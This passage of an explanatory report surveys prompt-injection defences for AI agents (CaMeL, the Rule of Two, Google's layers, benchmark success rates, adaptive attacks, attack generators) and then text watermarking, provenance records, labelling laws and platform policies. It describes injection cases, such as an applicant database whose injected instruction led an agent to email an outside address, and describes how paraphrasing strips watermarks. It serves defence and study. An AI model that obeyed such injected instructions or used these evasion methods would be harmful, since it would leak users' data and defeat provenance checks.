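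Garby and colleagues built an agent whose planning model can declare, before it sees any outside data, that a particular untrusted value may be used in a sensitive action. With this option, the agent completed 65% to 75% of ordinary banking tasks, depending on the model. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attempts, and in both the attacker had replaced the payment request in a file. Removing the option blocked that attack, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

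CaMeL doesn't check facts either. If a shopper asks about the kettle's guarantee, the quarantined model will extract the invented five-year promise and the program will pass it on, because no policy forbids showing a shopper a public product page. The labels record which page the claim came from, but not whether it is true or whether a person or a machine wrote it.

The tracking itself also has gaps. CaMeL adds a secret's label to a variable only when a step that changes the variable runs. If a program leaves a variable unchanged because an account balance is high, the unchanged value reveals something about the balance but doesn't carry the balance's label. An outsider would probably find this hard to exploit, since the program comes from the user's request and not from the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues wrote a machine-checked proof that their own interpreter doesn't leak this way.

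The protection can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an injection. A coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to the third agent, which sent the messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the injected instruction and added an email to an outside address.

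The new method sends instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, with the labels attached. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with the new method. The agents ran without policy checks, but a policy would also have been hard to apply here, because the labels it needed were lost when the summary became part of a request.

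### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Rule of Two" is much simpler to apply. Under this rule, an agent should have at most two of the lethal trifecta's three properties in any session that runs without human approval (quoted in Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

The assistant with Bob's document has all three abilities, since it reads notes that others can edit, opens private files and sends email. Under the Rule of Two, a person has to approve its work. CaMeL would let the same assistant email a known contact without asking, because it checks each use of the data instead of the agent's general abilities. That is more convenient for the user, but the developer has to write correct policies, which is harder than counting the agent's abilities for the Rule of Two.

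The rule also does not stop every attack. Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to the security organisation OWASP, told a security conference that attacks had worked with only two of the properties present. Zscaler's fake software licence, which needed no private files, is one example.

Fogel also warned that familiar restrictions can fail when applied to agents. In some attacks, a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included every command the attack required.

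### Google's layers

Google uses several defences at once in Workspace, its collection of office programs such as Gmail and Docs. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes four main layers.

Google uses fixed rules to require user confirmation for some actions, clean up web addresses, and restrict which tools an agent can use in sequence. It can change these rules quickly, so they are its first response to a new attack. It also uses trained detectors and language models with special instructions to look for injections, and it trains Gemini itself to ignore instructions in the data it reads.

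To keep these defences up to date, Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools, public reports, and outside researchers who receive rewards. A program called Simula generates variants of each attack, and Google uses these variants to retrain the detectors, revise the language models' instructions and train Gemini.

Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. If three defences each missed 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% of attacks would get past all three, compared with 10% if they all missed the same ones. Three of Google's four layers learn from the same collection of attacks, so they may well share weaknesses. The fixed rules are more likely to catch what the others miss, because a request for confirmation doesn't depend on recognising the attack.

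Google tests each improvement by attacking Workspace with and without it, but Gavish gives no success rates. The 75% increase he reports is in the generation of test data and does not measure how many attacks still work.

### What the success rates measure

Anthropic publishes more detailed figures than most developers in its system cards, the reports that companies release with new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. The tests of coding and computer-use agents left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds in its products. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models tested, so resistance to injections does not show that a model is cautious in general.

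About two weeks later, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reported that the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests, mostly without the extra safeguards. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, mainly when it had to operate a graphical interface.

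*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July results from the Gray Swan benchmark for attackers with up to 15 attempts. They succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. They succeeded in 30.4% and 43.9% of cases against OpenAI's two other GPT-5.6 models.

Most other published figures can't be compared so directly. The table shows how much the rate for a single model can change with the test conditions, using figures that VentureBeat took from Anthropic's cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Both models are now out of date.

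| Model and setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | Rate per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser | Rate per attempt | On | 0.5% |

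A company could truthfully quote either the first row or the third for the same model. OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 is even harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, it covers only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services, and reports a robustness score for which higher is better. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that Google's automated testing of Gemini 4 rewards new ways of manipulating the model, but that Google hasn't published how many ways the testing covers.

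The number of attempts matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives a success rate of 4.7% for one attempt against that model. If attempts were independent, the rate for 100 attempts would be 99%, but the measured rate was 63%. Some situations are probably much easier to attack than others, so extra attempts add little in the hard ones. For example, if an attacker had a 2% chance per attempt in half of all situations and no chance in the other half, the average would still be 1%, but the attacker would succeed within 100 attempts in only about 43% of situations.

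This also makes a low average hard to interpret. Anthropic tested a version of its browser extension running Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. About 1% of the attacks succeeded, a rate Anthropic called a "meaningful risk". That average could come from one environment in a hundred where every attack worked, or from one success in every environment.

Opus 5 later reduced the failure rate to zero in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a large improvement on Opus 4.8, and a failure rate of one third no longer describes current models. But the result covers only the attacks and scenarios that Anthropic chose, and a real attacker can look for others.

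### More attacks, weaker agents

An attack that works against an unprotected model is a poor test of a defence, because the defence's developers may have prepared for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the developers of most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

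Developers try to prepare for new attacks by having one model write injections and training another to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues found that a larger collection of attacks doesn't always make the trained agent safer. They ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against a small Qwen model, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

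The team then used two methods to train two small models on each collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the tasks itself and receives a score, as in the formula with *U* and *A*. In imitation, it copies the actions of a model whose input contained no injection. The team tested each agent against three new attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo and counted only the result of the most successful attack. The last column shows how many ordinary tasks each agent could still complete.

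| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks | Ordinary tasks completed (RL-Hammer / PISmith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 55% / 61% |
| Qwen, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 49% / 54% |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 30% / 26% |
| Llama, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 15% / 16% |

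The larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Two of those differences are only one or two tasks, so the finding rests mostly on the first row. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the team had chosen the 40 tasks because simple attacks on them already worked against the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates are higher than they would be for a random set of tasks.

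He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Once an attack generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by rewording the trick than by looking for a new one. Both generators had rules to encourage variety, but the rules measured differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its rule by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on these attacks may learn to resist thousands of versions of one trick but remain vulnerable to others.

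This explanation is plausible, and if it is correct, Google's variants of known attacks could have the same weakness. But the experiment didn't isolate the effect of repetition, because the two collections also differed in other ways.

A low success rate for attacks is hard to judge unless the developer also reports how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. The last column of the table shows that before training, Qwen completed 62% of ordinary tasks and Llama 40%. The Llama agents trained by imitation were among the hardest to hijack, but they could do very little useful work, and an agent that often gives up offers an attacker fewer chances.

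The PIPETTE training system sorts successful attacks by method and gives its attack generator an extra reward for finding a new method. It also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. The resulting Qwen agent completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original. Pre-written attacks almost never worked, but attacks that a language model could revise about 250 times per task still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 tasks. Few human attackers would have the patience to write that many versions.

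### Fixing the model or limiting the damage

Many specialists doubt that anyone can fully fix prompt injection. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and Fogel both doubt it because models don't separate instructions from data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also said the problem may never be fully solved. Schneier considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks, which fits the recent results for Opus 5.

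Some systems are designed for security even when the model is fooled. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper that recommends restricting what agents can do instead of making them fully general. CaMeL, a detailed version of this idea, uses a fixed plan that still works if an attacker words an injection in an entirely new way, which no training method or detector can guarantee.

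The two positions are compatible, because training affects whether injected instructions can manipulate a model, and design affects what happens if they do. But they lead to different priorities. A developer who relies on training has to worry about every new attack, while one who relies on design has to worry about every mistake in the policies and connection the labels don't cover.

Guarantees by design seem most practical for agents with a narrow job, such as paying invoices only to approved suppliers, because the policy is short and the developer can list the permitted recipients in advance. They are harder to recommend for a general assistant because they still prevent it from completing many ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their method tended to interfere less with more capable models, so this problem may shrink as models improve.

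For an assistant that only summarises public pages, training and spotlighting may be enough, since a successful injection can do little more than spoil the summary. If the assistant can send private files, spend money or delete data, a developer should have a check that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, even if the model has passed every published test.

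## How publishers, platforms and regulators handle AI-written text

CaMeL and similar systems protect an AI agent when it reads a page. Publishers can remove some of the dangers before the page goes online, and platforms and regulators can restrict AI-written text or require marks that show where it came from.

### Checks before publication

If the kettle shop's owner still wants a language model to write his product pages, ordinary software can check each draft before it is published.

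Publishing software can rebuild the page from a short list of permitted HTML tags, such as those for paragraphs and headings, and drop scripts, comments and style rules. Any sentence that a style rule was hiding then becomes visible, so somebody may notice it. The software should also remove characters that take up no space on the screen, which an attacker can use to encode a message for programs. It needs exceptions for emoji and for languages such as Persian, which use some of these characters legitimately. Finding such characters doesn't prove an attack. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) report in *Watermarks Without Verification* that users found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output in 2025, and that OpenAI called them a by-product of training.

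| Check | Risk it reduces | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remove invisible characters and unsafe markup | Hidden instructions, malicious scripts | Instructions in plain view |
| Verify links and package names | Invented packages, links to fake sites | A site or package that changes hands later |
| Scan for secrets | Leaked keys and passwords | Secrets that the agent has encoded or altered |
| Record the model, its instructions and its sources | Slow or incomplete clean-up | Harm done before anyone consults the record |

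A link check should confirm that the linked site exists and identify who runs it. The check is worth repeating every few months because domains change owners.

A publisher knows which passwords and keys the agent could read, so its software can search the draft for those exact strings. This will find a password that looks like an ordinary word, which a general-purpose scanner can miss.

If the supplier's data sheet is found to contain an instruction to AI systems, the owner can use the record of sources to find every page the model wrote from that sheet. The record alone does not stop the model from following such an instruction.

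None of these checks would catch the invented five-year guarantee, because it is an ordinary sentence with no link, script or password. Someone has to compare the page with the data sheet. A program could shorten the job by listing every number in the draft that isn't in the data sheet.

### The green-list watermark

The shop's private record doesn't help a stranger who finds the text somewhere else. A statistical watermark stays in copied text because it is a pattern in the choice of words. The green-list method from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) is the easiest kind to explain.

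Before the model picks each token, software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens and uses the result to randomly split the vocabulary into a new green list and a new red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the green tokens, and the model picks as usual.

The watermark mainly affects choices where the model has more than one likely word. Suppose a sentence about the weather is equally likely to continue with "grey" or "overcast", and only "grey" is green. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of "grey" by e² ≈ 7.4, so the model picks it about 88% of the time. But if a red word had a 99.9% probability before the bonus, the model will still pick it about 99.3% of the time, even if every alternative is green.

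A detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. It recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If a text has *T* tokens, *g* is the share that would be green by chance and *G* is the number of green tokens found, then, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) explains, the strength of the evidence is

*z* = (*G* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*))

For 200 tokens, of which 130 are green when chance would give half,

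*z* = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

By the usual approximation, about one unwatermarked text in 90,000 would score this high. *REMARK-LLM* (2023) uses a *z* of 4 as its threshold for a strong watermark. The approximation is a little optimistic, since detectors based on *z* raise more false alarms than it predicts (*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, 2025).

Any watermark of this kind is harder to detect reliably in short texts. If 26 of 40 tokens are green, the share is still 65%, but *z* is only 1.9, and about 3% of unwatermarked texts would score at least that high.

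Editing does more damage than one might expect. If the four preceding tokens determine each list, changing one token also changes the lists at the next four positions. A position keeps its mark only if all five tokens survive, so when an editor replaces a random fraction *r* of the tokens,

share of positions left intact = (1 − *r*)⁵

Replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 59% of positions intact and lowers the *z* of 4.2 to about 2.5. Replacing 25% leaves 24% intact and lowers it to about 1.0, which is too low to count as evidence. A designer can make the watermark harder to remove by basing each list on fewer preceding tokens, or by using the same lists throughout, but outsiders can then work out the lists more easily.

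### SynthID-Text

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of it in Claude. In its usual configuration, the watermark uses a secret key to settle word choices that the model would otherwise make at random, without adding a bonus to the probability of particular words.

The software draws several candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities. It scores each candidate using the key and the preceding tokens (generally four, according to *Watermarking* (2026)). It then compares the candidates in pairs over several rounds, keeping the higher-scoring one from each pair.

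In a single round, the model draws two words, each with a score of 0 or 1, and the higher score wins. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" scores 1, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so it wins 75% of the time. The scores depend on the preceding words, so "overcast" may score 1 elsewhere, and over many sentences each word appears about as often as it would have anyway. The winners' average score is still higher than chance would give, and the detector measures this difference. When only one word is possible, both draws are the same and the result carries no signal.

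Google compared user ratings for about 20 million Gemini responses, with and without its watermark, and found no significant loss of quality. Nemecek and colleagues independently tested the watermark on two open models. It changed the models' prose no more than a new random seed did. On programming problems, one model did equally well with the watermark, while the share the other solved fell from 63.8% to 60.7%.

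*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (2026) argues that watermarks can cause factual errors. If a model copying from a data sheet gives similar probabilities to 1.7 and 1.5 litres for a kettle's capacity, the watermark may lead it to choose the wrong number. Leaving predictable tokens unmarked doesn't fully solve this, because dates and numbers are often hard for models to predict. The objection is strongest for methods that add a bonus to the scores of certain tokens. SynthID-Text's usual configuration should choose the correct token as often as ordinary random sampling would.

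### How well detection works

OpenAI announced a text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. In some older methods, the watermark's key determines every random choice the model makes, so the same prompt tends to produce the same answer every time. With textGrain, the developer can cap how much of the model's randomness the watermark uses, which keeps some variety (Desmarais, *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules*). The table gives detection rates when the detector wrongly flags 1% of unwatermarked texts. OpenAI's figures come from Southern (2026), *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

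| Text | SynthID-Text on two open models (Nemecek and colleagues) | textGrain (OpenAI's tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 39% | about 80% |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 56% to 59% | 92% to 95%, depending on the test |
| 400 tokens, 10% of words replaced by synonyms | Not tested | 66% |
| 400 tokens, 25% of words replaced | Not tested | 17% |

The columns don't show which method is better, because the models and texts differ and OpenAI tested its own product. Nemecek and colleagues also used a simple detector that averages the scores. Google offers a trained detector, but *TextSeal* (2026) did not use it because it gives no guarantee about false alarms.

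AI-written code is much harder to identify than AI-written prose. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.55 and 0.57 on code from the two models. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

Paraphrasing usually removes the watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), it erased every green-list watermark that the detector had found and 58 of 59 SynthID ones. SynthID-Text looked especially weak in this test because its detector had found only 20% of the watermarks before any paraphrasing. Better detectors and longer texts help. The detector in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) still identified 64% of 1,500-token texts after eight rounds of paraphrasing, compared with 24% for the standard detector, though by then the text had badly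 deteriorated.

False alarms matter most when someone faces an accusation. In the forensic study, the SynthID detector flagged 10 of 184 unwatermarked human texts that had been run through a paraphrasing tool. As with injection detectors, the share of flags that are false also depends on how rare the target is. If 50 of 1,000 essays are watermarked, a detector that finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 40 essays correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so about one in five accusations based on its flags would be false.

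A correct detection can also mislead. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that a press release drafted by a person may carry the watermark after Claude has tidied or translated it. Anthropic says proofreading leaves very little signal because nearly all the words are still the writer's. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word.

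### Signed records

A signed provenance record is attached to a file and describes how the file was made. The common standard is C2PA, which camera makers and photo editors also use. The software computes a hash of the file, adds a statement about the file's origin and signs both with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the record and whether the file has changed since, but can't use that key to forge a new record.

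A signed record is much stronger evidence than a watermark, but it's also much easier to lose. Re-saving the file or taking a screenshot can remove the record, and plain text has no obvious place to keep one. A publisher could sign a whole document, but copying a paragraph into a web form drops the signature. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* accordingly describes signed records for supported files and watermarks for text.

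A company that watermarks AI-written text normally controls who can check for the mark, because the detector needs a secret key. As of early December 2026, Anthropic offered its detector only to approved groups, including regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some business customers checking their own output. OpenAI also restricts access to its detector. A public detector would let an attacker edit a text until the mark disappeared, but restricting access leaves most readers unable to check for the mark.

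Outsiders can't check the privacy promises either. Anthropic states that its watermark can't identify a user. Nemecek and colleagues accept that the published method contains no identifying information, but point out that a company could give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by trying every key on it. Only an audit of the keys could rule this out.

### Marking rules in the EU and China

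Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can read and detect. Anyone who uses AI to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that they used AI, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

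The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice in June 2026, with measures for meeting these duties. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that follow the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while others must show that their own approach is good enough.

The exemptions are wide. The law exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially alter the user's text. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the final guidance also excludes translations, source code, short outputs and machine-to-machine output. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) gives the threshold for short texts as 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

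These exemptions are reasonable because watermarks work poorly on code and short passages, but they cover much of the text that causes security problems. A hidden instruction is usually one sentence long, and an invented package name usually appears in code. The kettle page probably needs no visible label either, since an ordinary product description is unlikely to count as a matter of public interest.

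Companies have complied in different ways. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. By early December it listed several older models as supported, although six of those may lose the mark if a developer changes certain settings. OpenAI switched on its watermark for ChatGPT users in the EU in November, according to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, and lets API customers choose whether to use it.

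No fine for breaking the marking rules seems to have become public by early December 2026, only days after the last deadline. Enforcement may also be difficult, because the Act requires marks to be effective, robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. Desmarais notes that no clear benchmark exists for how well they must work, so a regulator could hardly say whether a 17% detection rate after moderate editing breaks the law.

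China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and rely more on visible labels. AI services must put a visible notice on generated text in many cases and add a hidden label to file metadata. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell readers whether the content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be AI-generated. Article 50 places no such duty on platforms. The Chinese approach gives readers more information as long as the labels survive, but a visible notice is even easier to delete from copied text than a watermark. The rules forbid removing labels, but this will deter ordinary users more than attackers.

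### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Platforms can set stricter rules than the law does. On 20 March 2026, volunteer editors of the English-language Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the earlier rule covered only new articles written from scratch. Editors may still use a model to translate articles or to suggest small corrections to their own writing. The German-language edition had already adopted a broader ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

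Wikipedia's editors banned AI-generated content partly because they had too much to check. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes one editor as saying that editors were "being overwhelmed" by reports about language models. Under the ban, an editor can remove an article for breaking the rule without first disproving every sentence.

Proving that someone broke the rule is harder. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the policy tells editors not to rely on writing style alone and to consider the person's editing history and whether the text meets Wikipedia's standards. A watermark wouldn't prove a violation either, because Wikipedia allows AI translation and Claude's translations carry its watermark. The policy sets no specific penalties, though repeated misuse can lead to a suspension or a permanent ban (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

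The programming forum Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release. Its moderators had found that the answers looked convincing but were often wrong, and that they arrived faster than volunteers could check them. In 2023, the company behind the site told moderators to stop suspending users based on AI detectors, which it believed were producing false accusations. Many moderators went on strike in protest, although both sides accepted the ban and disagreed only about what counted as proof that a user had broken it.

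Wikipedia's approach seems better for a site that cares about accuracy, because an editor can check a citation without knowing who wrote the sentence. But it takes more time per article, and the volunteers are short of time. Moltbook, by contrast, tries to keep people out, but its maths test is no better at showing whether a person or an AI chose the words.

### What a mark can't show, and who can still use it

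A provenance mark can indicate which system produced a text, but not whether the text is true or safe. The kettle page would carry the same watermark on its correct price as on its false guarantee. OpenAI cautions that its watermark can't verify accuracy, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex*. Light editing makes this worse, because someone could delete the word "not" from a watermarked paragraph stating that a kettle does not release nickel and leave the watermark almost intact.

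An attacker can also avoid the mark by paraphrasing the text, writing it himself, or running an open model on his own computer without the watermarking software. The Next Web (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mark identifies text from honest users but misses text from people who deliberately evade it. This is largely true, so nobody should assume that unmarked text is safe or was written by a person.

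Marks can still help people who don't need to catch every attacker. An honest publisher who signs documents can prove that an altered copy isn't theirs. For example, if a competitor adds a warning about nickel to a shop's safety leaflet and circulates it, the original signature won't match the altered copy.

Developers who build training corpora could benefit more, because each one holds the key to its own watermark. Anthropic, for example, can search its web data for text by Claude even if nobody else can. A developer has most reason to find text from its own models, since text from a related model is the most likely to pass on hidden traits. Finding other companies' text is harder because each company uses its own key and there is no shared detector. Removing all marked text would also miss text that someone had paraphrased.

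Investigators can combine many short texts. Suppose a network of sites publishes 100 pages of 200 tokens each, and paraphrasing has reduced the share of green tokens to 52%. One page has 104 green tokens, which gives a *z* of about 0.6 and shows nothing. All the pages together have 10,400 green tokens out of 20,000:

*z* = (10,400 − 10,000) / √(20,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.7

That would be strong evidence that one company's model helped write the pages, provided they weren't copies of each other. The investigator would need a detector that reports scores rather than just a yes or no, which is one of the things Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release. She would still have to find out who ran the sites, because millions of people use the same model.
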